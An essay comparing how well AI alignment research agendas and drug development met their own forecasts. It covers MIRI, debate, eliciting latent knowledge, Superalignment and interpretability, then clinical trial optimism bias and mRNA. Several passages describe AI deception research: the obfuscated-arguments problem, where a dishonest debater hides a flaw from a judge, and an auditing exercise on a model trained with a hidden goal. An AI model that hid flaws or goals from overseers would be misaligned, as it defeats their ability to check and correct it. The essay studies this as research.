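Alignment researchers have no agreed test of whether their work has succeeded. Fusion physicists have disagreed for decades about when fusion power will arrive, but a grid operator can tell whether a plant is supplying electricity. If an AI system behaves well, its training may have worked, or the system may still be too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, described a small example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. Around 2022, his DeepMind group had a chatbot that answered factual questions and mostly avoided racist remarks.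 After the group also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems.

Irving expects a much bigger change when AI goes well beyond human ability, so he doesn't trust good results from today's models to carry over. Dario Amodei, then his colleague at OpenAI, disagreed in their blackboard discussions in 2018 or 2019, expecting that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Nobody can test either forecast yet, and the answer may come too late to be useful.

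Researchers' judgment can still be checked against the milestones they set for their own agendas. This is a generous standard, because they choose the milestones, usually grade their own progress, and could meet every one without getting much closer to a safe system. The best-known agendas also aren't a random sample of the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links to work in the field, and most of that work never had a public forecast.

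### MIRI's theory programme

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

From 2013 MIRI's main agenda was *agent foundations*. The usual mathematics of rational choice treats an agent as standing outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. A real AI is part of its world and much smaller than it, and has to reason about itself and any successor it builds. MIRI wanted a theory for that case. Its researchers thought that developers without one would be too confused to direct a powerful system toward any goal, though they didn't expect the theory itself to be a design for a safe AI.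 One well-known result, *logical induction*, shows how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. The probabilities behave like market prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit without limit.

MIRI also forecast its own progress every year, which is rare in any field. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists three years of these forecasts alongside the grades MIRI later gave itself, on a scale from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable").

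| Problem | Forecasts for 2015, 2016, 2017 | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about mathematics, and learning about a world one is part of | 3, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Trusting a more capable successor | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Tolerating design errors | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Specifying values | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

MIRI met eight of the 15 forecasts, beat four and missed three. The average forecast was 2.4 and the average grade was 2.7, so the forecasts were slightly too pessimistic on average. This is the clearest documented case of alignment researchers meeting their own forecasts for an agenda.

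MIRI's forecasting record is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, made the forecasts, and he and his colleague Scott Garrabrant graded the results. The forecasts were off by 14 points in total, while a forecast of 3 ("modest") in every box would have been off by 17. If the gaps are squared, as in a Brier score, the 3s do slightly better, with a total of 29 against 32 for the actual forecasts. MIRI had also regrouped its problems by 2018, putting most of the last three rows into one category. The new categories have nine forecasts, and the three misses disappear. MIRI itself warned readers that the new grouping made its forecasts look better than they were.

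In 2017 MIRI started a second programme, which relied more on software engineers. Its researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. The alternative would be just as general but transparent from the start. Soares wrote in *2018 Update* (2018) that "none of us expect this research to die soon" and that some colleagues hoped it would open a way into every basic alignment problem. He also called it "blue sky" research and claimed only that it had "a shot". MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not check its progress.

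Two years later, Soares said in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort, though some colleagues still hoped to rescue the work. Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Money wasn't the problem, since MIRI spent more in 2020 than in any other year from 2019 to 2024 and had its largest team. The verdict was candid, but nobody outside MIRI could learn much from the failure because the details were still private.

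In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) extended its pessimism to the rest of the field, judging it "very unlikely" that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It made policy and communications its priorities, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and partly because politicians and the public had been more receptive to warnings than expected. In June the agent foundations team left to work independently. According to the newsletter announcing this (MIRI, 2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results in the time available.

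That judgment is also a forecast, and it could be too pessimistic. One commenter on the strategy update thought that researchers might solve the technical problem within ten years. The commenter counted only 10 to 20 people who had tried original approaches to it, many of them starting from similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong idea about absolute rest, and then progress came suddenly. This example shows that a stalled field can recover, but not how often this happens. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also dissented, writing that research remained the institute's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

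By the end of 2025, MIRI was supporting only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" (MIRI, 2025). The posts MIRI listed on its blog in autumn 2026 were about advocacy and governance.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of an AI to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous, because each reply picks out one disputed point. Suppose one copy, Alice, gives a count of the prime numbers below about a million, and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and the other copy, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's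 addition and whether that number is prime.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They also ran one experiment, in which two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a weak classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

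"AI safety via debate" gave no date or probability for its approach succeeding. The approach depended entirely on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper said that only experiments could show where this was true. That makes it one of the more careful proposals in the field, and it gave later researchers a specific claim to test.

Elizabeth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. She and her colleagues kept finding ways for the dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block each one, until they found one they could not block. Barnes and Christiano called it the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater builds a long, plausible argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and neither debater knows where.

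Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument of the same length. Barnes and Christiano found they could build long arguments with a hard-to-find flaw for all the physics questions they had been studying.

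The PSPACE proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own resources. They wrote that their earlier hope had been "overly optimistic". Christiano helped invent the debate method, so this is an example of researchers publishing the strongest evidence against their own approach.

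Researchers kept working on debate, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the game so that Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each of Alice's steps, and Alice, the prover, has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If she has hidden a mistake that neither of them can find, Bob can give low probabilities, and she can't show that any of them is unreasonable. Some honest arguments lose too, because the method works only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because of a bad definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, according to the July 2026 revision.

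Experiments on debate have given mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Debate helped weaker judges when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Without that advantage, it was not consistently better than asking the judge directly. Some early evidence suggested that training a model through debate made it less likely to exploit flaws in its reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the AI. All four worked less well as the AI grew stronger.

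Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." The inventors suspected early on that the original idea had a serious flaw, and they later confirmed it. The agenda is still active after eight years.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Barnes and Christiano thought that if debaters couldn't reliably find mistakes, people would need a way to trust what a model had learned without making it argue for every conclusion. Christiano had by then left OpenAI, and in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its first report, published that December, set out the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

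The report describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If thieves taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the AI might work out that the diamond was gone while people watching the screen still saw it. ARC wanted to train a second program, a "reporter", to answer questions using what the AI knows. But two very different reporters would score perfectly in training. One honestly translates the AI's knowledge, and the other predicts what a person watching the screen would believe. They give the same answer to every question whose answer people can check, so the trainer can't tell by checking answers which one training has produced.

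Christiano and his co-authors wrote that many approaches remained untried and that they saw little reason yet to think they were stuck, but they gave no date for solving the problem. They looked for a method that would work even in the worst case, and tested each candidate by trying to invent a situation in which it failed. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but none of the winning ideas solved the problem in full.

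ARC then turned to the more basic question of why the camera usually shows a diamond. If researchers could explain this, they could raise an alarm whenever the camera showed a diamond for some other reason. That requires a mathematical theory of explanations for neural networks that fall short of proof, which ARC calls heuristic arguments. By 2025, ARC had settled on the much more modest target of estimating a network's average output from its weights more accurately than by running it on random inputs with the same amount of compute. Progress on this target can be measured, which was hardly possible for the original goal, but reaching it would be far from solving the diamond problem.

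So the 2021 problem has proved harder than the report's tone suggested, though ARC had promised very little. ARC's founder, Christiano, also left for government, becoming head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, according to the MIRI newsletter. Work on the agenda continued. In 2026 Resolution, a new research organisation where Irving works, described ARC as scaling up and said that work on heuristic arguments had been producing conjectures in complexity theory that people from other areas might be able to settle.

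### Wentworth's plan

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is one of the few people with an alignment agenda to have estimated its chance of success. In "The Plan", a December 2021 post, he proposed to clear up basic confusions about what agents are and then build an AI that learns human values. He gave this a better than 50/50 chance of working in time. His median date for human-level AI was then 10 to 15 years away, so he expected success by the early or middle 2030s.

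His main technical idea is that the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different minds will end up with much the same ones. If that is true, people could look inside an AI for its concept of a tree or a person and expect to find something they recognise. Wentworth and David Lorell made this precise with *natural latents*. A natural latent for a system satisfies two conditions:

- Given the latent, the parts of the system are approximately independent of each other.
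- Anyone can recover the latent from the system even if one part is missing.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example of a natural latent. Two distant pockets of the gas are related only through their shared temperature, and a thermometer in either one will measure it. Wentworth and Lorell proved that, under suitable conditions, two agents that make the same predictions must have matching natural latents, even if the rest of their internal models differ.

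Wentworth has published an update to his research plan nearly every year. In 2022 he forecast that within a year or two the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Interpretability became very popular, but the field didn't converge. By the end of 2024 MIRI had turned to policy, and many other researchers were working on evaluations or on ways to contain untrustworthy models. Wentworth had shifted his own plan toward decoding that internal language, and may have overestimated how persuasive others would find the case for it.

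His theorems are real progress on the first half of the plan, but by the end of 2024 he had not turned them into a working tool for reading the concepts in a large model, which the second half depends on. The work appears to be continuing. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba wrote that she had moved from MIRI's communications team to technical work and would spend part of the year writing up background ideas. A reader replied that they looked forward to more of "John's natural abstractions thoughts". The original forecast can't be scored yet because the time he allowed runs into the 2030s.

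### OpenAI's four years

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The announcement said that success wasn't guaranteed but that the team's leaders were optimistic.

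The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run many copies of it, so that they would not have to solve the whole problem themselves. To check it, they had to know whether weak supervisors can train a stronger model. In December 2023 they published an experiment that trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor rather than simply copying its mistakes, and with the team's best method it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5. The team reported that the method worked much less well on other tasks.

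Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI dissolved the team. MIRI reported that Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The project lost staff and resources when its technical idea had hardly been tested. Like the 1976 fusion plan, the forecast was conditional on support that, by Leike's account, didn't arrive. But Sutskever and Leike ran the team from inside the company, and should have been much better placed than ERDA's planners to judge whether the support would come.

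OpenAI later created a separate mission alignment team to promote the company's stated purpose. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI broke up this team too, and that its seven members moved to other teams in early 2026. The two teams are easy to confuse, but only the first made the four-year promise.

The original idea has done better than the organisation that proposed it. The AI agents that outdid two human researchers in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment were working on the same question of weak supervisors and strong models. Resolution is also investing heavily in automated research, but it warns that AI still lacks the best researchers' sense of which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing, and that mistakes in this judgement can be very hard to catch. An automated alignment researcher of some kind looks likely by July 2027, seven months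 from now, but a solution to alignment does not.

### Safety with a mathematical guarantee

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. David Dalrymple, its first programme director, wanted AI to come with the kind of safety case that engineers make for a bridge or a nuclear plant. People would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must not happen there. An AI would then propose a plan with a proof that the chance of a violation was below an agreed limit. A much simpler program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed.

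A safety proof holds only if its model of the world is right. If a proof puts the risk at one in a million but the model has a 5% chance of leaving out something important, the proof gives very little information about the total risk. Lindl's 10,000 simulations of laser fusion had the same limitation. To address this, Dalrymple proposed using models with explicit uncertainty and starting in areas where engineers already have good models.

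ARIA exists to fund research with a high risk of failure, and it planned the programme in stages instead of estimating its odds of success. It had intended to fund a new organisation to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs, but general-purpose systems were improving so quickly at mathematics and programming that this made less sense. In late 2025 it shifted its effort towards the languages and tools in which people and AI would write the models. Faster progress in AI therefore removed part of the work, which is unusual among these agendas, where it has mostly meant less time. It is still unclear who will write a good enough model of anything as complicated as a hospital or a city, which is a harder problem.

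### Reading a network from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's internal activity, what it is computing. Single neurons are a poor place to start, because networks store many more concepts than they have neurons and each neuron takes part in several. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It rewrites a list of neuron activations x as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary:

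x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each d is a fixed direction in activation space, each f is the strength of the feature along that direction, and training pushes most f values to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining feature will stand for one concept.

In October 2023 a team at Anthropic, led by Chris Olah, used the method on a very small language model and found thousands of features that people could recognise. The company said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Anthropic then scaled up the method and, in May 2024, extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

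In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoder features were useful for a practical task, recognising harmful requests. If the features captured real concepts, detectors built on them should still work on requests that looked different from those in training. The team compared these detectors with a linear probe, a much older and simpler method that draws one boundary through the raw activations. The probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the detectors built on features were clearly worse. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and publicly explained why, although its members had helped to develop them and had released a large set for others to use.

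DeepMind's negative result was a failure of one tool at one kind of task, and it doesn't show that networks are unreadable. The team thought the method could still help people explore a model when they didn't know what to look for. But Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said later that year that the most ambitious version of interpretability he had once hoped for was "probably dead". He expected interpretability to be one useful safeguard among several. In the same month as the negative result, Anthropic published diagrams that traced how a model reached particular answers, including how it chose a rhyme before writing the line. Anthropic said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

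Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, set the agenda's most specific target in April 2025. He wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but worried that AI might advance too quickly for the work to be finished in time. The deadline is either less than a month or nearly thirteen months away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. "Most model problems" is even vaguer, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems.

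Interpretability can be judged more fairly by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether researchers find it. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, one group trained a model to have a hidden goal, and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to it failed. Because the first group knew the goal, the teams couldn't grade their own answers leniently. A few dozen such trials, with problems chosen by outsiders, would give a success rate for interpretability, though only for problems that someone thought to plant.

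### Flawed ideas, lost teams and short deadlines

These agendas stopped or changed direction for different reasons, and a count of "failed" agendas would hide that.

| Agenda | Main reason for the change | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Slow progress, cause unclear | No longer a main effort since 2020 |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Leaders thought time was too short | Team left to work independently |
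| Debate | A flaw in the idea | Active, with a partial repair |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | No method survived the worst case | Narrower goal, ARC growing |
| Wentworth's plan | No major change | Apparently active |
| Superalignment | Leaders left, too little computing power | Dissolved |
| Safeguarded AI | General-purpose AI improved quickly | Revised |
| Sparse autoencoders | A simpler method did better | Lower priority at Google DeepMind |

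Blaming the speed of AI progress can protect an agenda from its critics, as blaming Congress for not funding the work can in fusion, because researchers can give up the agenda without conceding that it was wrong. Their early writing provides a partial check on this explanation. In 2018 Soares already thought that "haste is essential" and was uncertain how much time remained. He gave up on the 2017 programme two years later because it was too slow, but he had planned for a deadline from the beginning, so the research had mostly gone worse than he hoped. The explanation is more convincing for 2024, when MIRI could name two systems that had surprised some of its staff.

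Staff changes are also hard for outsiders to interpret. Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI* that he left the UK institute for family reasons, and he continued to work on debate. Leike left OpenAI over a disagreement about priorities. Neither departure is evidence against the technical work, but the closing of MIRI's agent foundations team reflected its sponsors' judgement of the research.

Irving now gives the lowest odds of anyone in this section who is still starting new work. He is co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, which began in 2026 with plans to raise $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders describe their projects as bets, "all of which could fail", and say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone, but they hope that one of many will. If ten independent bets each had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at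 least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The real figure is probably lower, because the bets aren't independent. Most need AI to speed up the research, and all need enough time before superintelligence arrives.

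## Drug discovery

Alignment researchers mostly grade their own progress, but drug developers can't. Before a trial begins, they must name its *end point*, the outcome that will determine whether the drug worked, such as how long patients survive. A government regulator then judges whether the results justify selling the drug. Companies and universities also put thousands of drugs through the same stages every decade, so we can count how often researchers' hopes for a treatment came true.

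### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A typical project begins with a *target*, usually a protein that researchers believe contributes to a disease. Chemists or biologists look for a molecule that acts on the target and try the best candidates in cells and animals. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase I usually involves 20 to 100 people and mainly tests safety and dose. In Phase II, doctors give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo in 300 to 3,000 patients, normally in a *randomised trial*, which assigns patients to groups by chance. The company then applies to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for approval. Approval commonly comes eight to ten years after the first human test.

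Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated success rates for 2014 to 2023 from 10,954 programmes, each covering one drug for one disease.

| Stage | Share that passed | Share of Phase I entrants still left |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 13.2% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 6.7% |

Phase II is the hardest stage because it is usually the first real test of whether the target matters to the disease. The overall success rate also varies by disease, from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory disease, with cancer at 4.7%. A researcher who used the average for all drugs to estimate a new cancer drug's chance of success would therefore start with an estimate about 40% too high.

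These rates depend on more than whether drugs work, because companies also abandon drugs that they no longer expect to sell well. Chancellor reports that the Phase I rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs of benefit in Phase I and stop weak drugs sooner. The rates also depend on the source of the data. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that databases curated by the industry may be biased. Using records on more than 21,000 compounds, they put the overall rate at about 14%, twice Chancellor's figure.

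### What became of 101 promises

Success rates for trials leave out the much larger number of laboratory findings that never reach a trial. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, started from the findings instead. They screened articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, and kept the 101 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then looked for what had happened to each by October 2002:

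- 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial.
- 19 had at least one trial with a favourable result.
- Five had led to a treatment with a licence.
- One of those was in wide use.

The articles were chosen by a rule that did not depend on what happened afterwards, so the results give a real rate, which the famous cases in artificial intelligence and fusion cannot.

About 5% of the promises led to a licence, which is not obviously a bad result. Drugs that have reached Phase I are licensed only slightly more often, and most of these findings were years away from that stage. However, a single finding can lead to several drugs, so each promise had more than one chance to succeed.

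It is also doubtful whether a printed promise is a forecast. An article that calls a finding promising makes a claim about feasibility, with no date or probability, and its authors may never have intended to develop a drug themselves. If they had privately given each finding a 10% chance of leading to a licence by 2002, their Brier score would have been 0.05, about as good as anyone could manage without knowing which findings would succeed. If they had privately believed 80%, it would have been 0.61. They could have printed the same words in both cases, so the study is better evidence of how much readers should discount such promises than of what the scientists believed.

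Most of the promises, 74 in all, had no published randomised trial, so they resemble fusion plans that never received their funding more than treatments that failed in a trial. Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of testing. When at least one author worked for a company, testing came about eight times faster (95% confidence interval three to 19). Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises*, took this to mean that companies mostly develop research they have been involved in from the start. Companies may also have been good at choosing which research to join, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

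Ioannidis writes that many scientists blamed the low success rate on the difficulty of moving good discoveries into hospitals. He suggests instead that basic scientists may often have made immature claims, based on one or two biological pathways when common diseases involve dozens of genes. The 27 tested findings don't show which explanation is right. Nineteen of them had a favourable trial, but a finding counted even if only one of several trials was favourable, and journals publish favourable results more readily.

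Stroke research provides some evidence on whether researchers can tell better treatments from worse ones. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, cites a review of 1,026 treatments tried in animals with strokes. The treatments that went on to human tests had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. Ioannidis concluded that the selection did not seem to follow rational principles. That's a little too strong, since a treatment that works six hours after a stroke may be a better choice than a more powerful one that works only in the first ten minutes. But the review does suggest that researchers were not picking the treatments with the best results in animals.

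### The effect a trial is designed to detect

By Phase III, researchers have to forecast a drug's effect much more exactly, because the number of patients they must enrol depends on how large an effect they expect. A small difference between two treatments is easy to confuse with chance, so detecting one takes more patients.

Cancer researchers usually express a new treatment's effect as a *hazard ratio*. The hazard is the rate at which surviving patients die, or the rate of relapse if relapse is the end point. The hazard ratio is the hazard with the new treatment divided by the hazard with the comparison treatment. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.75 means that patients on the new treatment die at a 25% lower rate at any given time, not that 25% fewer of them die in the end.

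For a trial with two equal groups, the number of deaths needed is approximately

D = 31.4 / (ln HR)²

where HR is the expected hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant 31.4 applies when researchers use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and want an 80% chance of passing it if the expected effect is real. Statisticians call that chance the trial's *power*. The formula gives:

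- about 65 deaths for a hazard ratio of 0.50
- about 380 for 0.75
- about 1,620 for 0.87

A reader can work out that a team planning for 380 deaths and 80% power assumed a hazard ratio of 0.75. If the true ratio is 0.87, which means about half the expected benefit, the trial's power is about 27%.

*Optimism Bias Leads to Inconclusive Results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) examined a consecutive series of Phase III trials from the National Cancer Institute's cooperative groups, networks of hospitals that test cancer treatments with US public money. The trials enrolled 150,232 patients and included 374 comparisons between treatments. The effect was as large as the researchers had expected in only 17% of the comparisons. Without optimism bias, the figure would be about half, since chance and honest error would push the results up as often as down.

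Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues (2018), in *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials*, repeated the analysis for 130 trials that the successor network published between 2007 and 2017. Both teams calculated the ratio between expected and observed effects. They describe the division in opposite directions, but in both papers a ratio above 1 means the treatment did worse than expected.

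| Measure | Trials from 1955 to 2006 | Trials from 2007 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio, trials with a clear result | 1.34 (conclusive) | 1.07 (significant) |
| Median ratio, other trials | 1.86 | 1.32 |
| Effect as large as expected | 17% | 9.8% |

If a team expects a hazard ratio of 0.70, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.34 means that it observes about 0.94, so most of the hoped-for benefit has disappeared. A team would get a ratio of 1.86 if it expected a hazard ratio of 0.54, meaning the death rate would be nearly halved, and then found no difference.

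The large gap in the unsuccessful trials is partly a result of sorting trials by statistical significance. Researchers chose the size of each trial so that a treatment that did as well as planned would nearly always reach significance. Any group of trials that missed significance must therefore contain large disappointments, even if the researchers had no bias. The share of all trials that reached the expected effect avoids this problem, and it is far below half in both periods.

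Zakeri and colleagues concluded that optimism bias had decreased, but the evidence for that is mixed. The ratios fell, but so did the share of trials that reached the expected effect. The ratios also describe somewhat different groups. Djulbegovic and colleagues counted 70% of their trials as conclusive, including many that gave a clear answer without favouring the new treatment. The ratio of 1.07 for the later trials covers only the 21.5% that found a significant benefit. A group made up only of successes would be expected to come closer to expectations.

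The pattern extends beyond publicly funded American trials. *Assumptions of expected benefits in randomized phase III trials* (Gan, You and colleagues, 2012) covered 253 cancer trials published in ten journals between 2005 and 2009. Where researchers had forecast a proportional improvement, the median shortfall was 13 percentage points, enough to turn an expected 30% reduction in deaths into 17%. Where they had forecast extra time before death or relapse, the shortfall was 1.4 months. Overall, 62.5% of the trials were negative.

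Researchers did much better with *checkpoint inhibitors*, cancer drugs that release a brake on the immune system so that it can attack tumours. In the trials covered by *Optimism Bias in the Design of Phase III Randomized Control Trials* (2022), these drugs did at least as well as researchers had assumed in 22 of 49 cases, or 45%. That is close to the 50% that unbiased researchers would achieve, although the paper concludes that optimism bias needs attention because most trials fell short. The sample covers only drugs that the FDA had approved, so it leaves out any similar drug that failed altogether.

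A serious objection to reading trial designs as forecasts is that researchers may choose the assumed effect to suit the number of patients they can recruit. Suppose a team thinks that a drug probably cuts the death rate by 13%, but the participating hospitals will see only 380 deaths in the time the funder allows. A trial designed to detect that effect would need about 1,620 deaths. The team can instead assume a hazard ratio of 0.75, a 25% cut, which makes 380 look sufficient, and get its trial approved. The gap between assumed and observed effects would then reflect a shortage of patients more than optimism. Zakeri and colleagues found that 64.6% of trials were published without a reason for the assumed effect size. This is consistent with researchers working backwards from the number of patients, but also with overconfidence.

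Djulbegovic and colleagues considered a related explanation, that inconclusive trials had failed to recruit as planned, and found that optimism contributed significantly. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a team can meet its recruitment target and still have planned too small a trial. Gan and colleagues provide better evidence, because the gap they found did not depend on whether industry had paid for the trial. Drug companies can usually afford to recruit more patients than universities can, so if recruitment were the main cause, the companies' forecasts should have been noticeably more accurate.

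Both explanations are probably partly right. Asking people for a private probability gets closer to what they believe, and researchers have since done this with trial investigators and outside oncologists.

Whatever the motive, the trial usually ends up too small for the effect it is likely to find. Van Zwet et al. (2023) estimated the power of trials in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews, and found that it was usually far below the 80% or 90% that their plans assumed. In such trials, a result tends to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated it. A team that uses a significant result from a small trial to plan the next one will therefore expect too much again, even if it reads the data honestly.

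### Messenger RNA

Funders and reviewers can also underestimate a research agenda. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins, so a patient injected with the right mRNA might produce a medicine in their own cells. In 1990 researchers in Wisconsin and California showed that mice made new proteins after mRNA was injected into their muscles. However, mRNA breaks down quickly, and the immune system tends to treat it as a sign of infection and respond with inflammation.

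Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent the 1990s trying to turn mRNA into treatments. Funders repeatedly rejected her grant applications, and in 1995 the university demoted her. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman reported that chemically altering some of mRNA's building blocks prevented much of the inflammation it otherwise caused. Few people noticed at first. In December 2020, American regulators authorised two COVID-19 vaccines based on altered mRNA, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and the other from Moderna. Each had prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in a Phase III trial. Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

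The sceptics were right that there was a problem. The German company CureVac used unaltered mRNA in its COVID-19 vaccine, which prevented only about 48% of cases in 2021, although a lower dose and newer variants of the virus may partly explain why it did worse than the successful vaccines. Those vaccines also depended on tiny fatty particles that other researchers had developed to carry the mRNA into cells. Karikó correctly judged that the approach was feasible before the evidence was strong, but her early work targeted heart disease and stroke, and in 1995 neither she nor her reviewers could have known that the first major success would be a vaccine against a new virus.

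Her case also shows a weakness in the count of 101 promises. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed the articles for only about twenty years, but thirty passed between the mouse experiment and the vaccines, so they would have counted mRNA as a failure. They also found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to have one. That is a sensible guide for most projects, but it could have been a bad one for mRNA.

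Karikó's success does not show that funders should back every researcher who persists. She is well known because the mRNA vaccines worked, and nobody has counted the researchers who spent as long on molecules that failed.

### The AI drug companies

Companies that use AI to find drugs have made more specific claims than most laboratory scientists, and several of those claims include dates. In January 2020 the British company Exscientia announced that the first drug molecule designed with AI was about to enter human trials. The molecule, DSP-1181, was a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo had found it in less than 12 months, instead of the usual four or five years. Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, told the BBC that AI could create all new drugs by the end of the decade.

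Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 after Phase I. In 2023 Exscientia stopped developing a cancer drug because it looked hard to find a dose that would be both effective and safe. The American company Recursion took over Exscientia in 2024 and shelved three drugs the following May to cut costs, as Fortune (2025) reported. Recursion's own lead drug, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, was a disappointment, according to PharmaVoice.

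Hopkins's date has not arrived, but clinical trials are so slow that most drugs that will reach patients by 2030 are already in trials. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that the industry launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026. Hopkins's forecast is almost certainly too early if he meant drugs on the market, but it may still come true if he meant molecules that chemists are starting to design.

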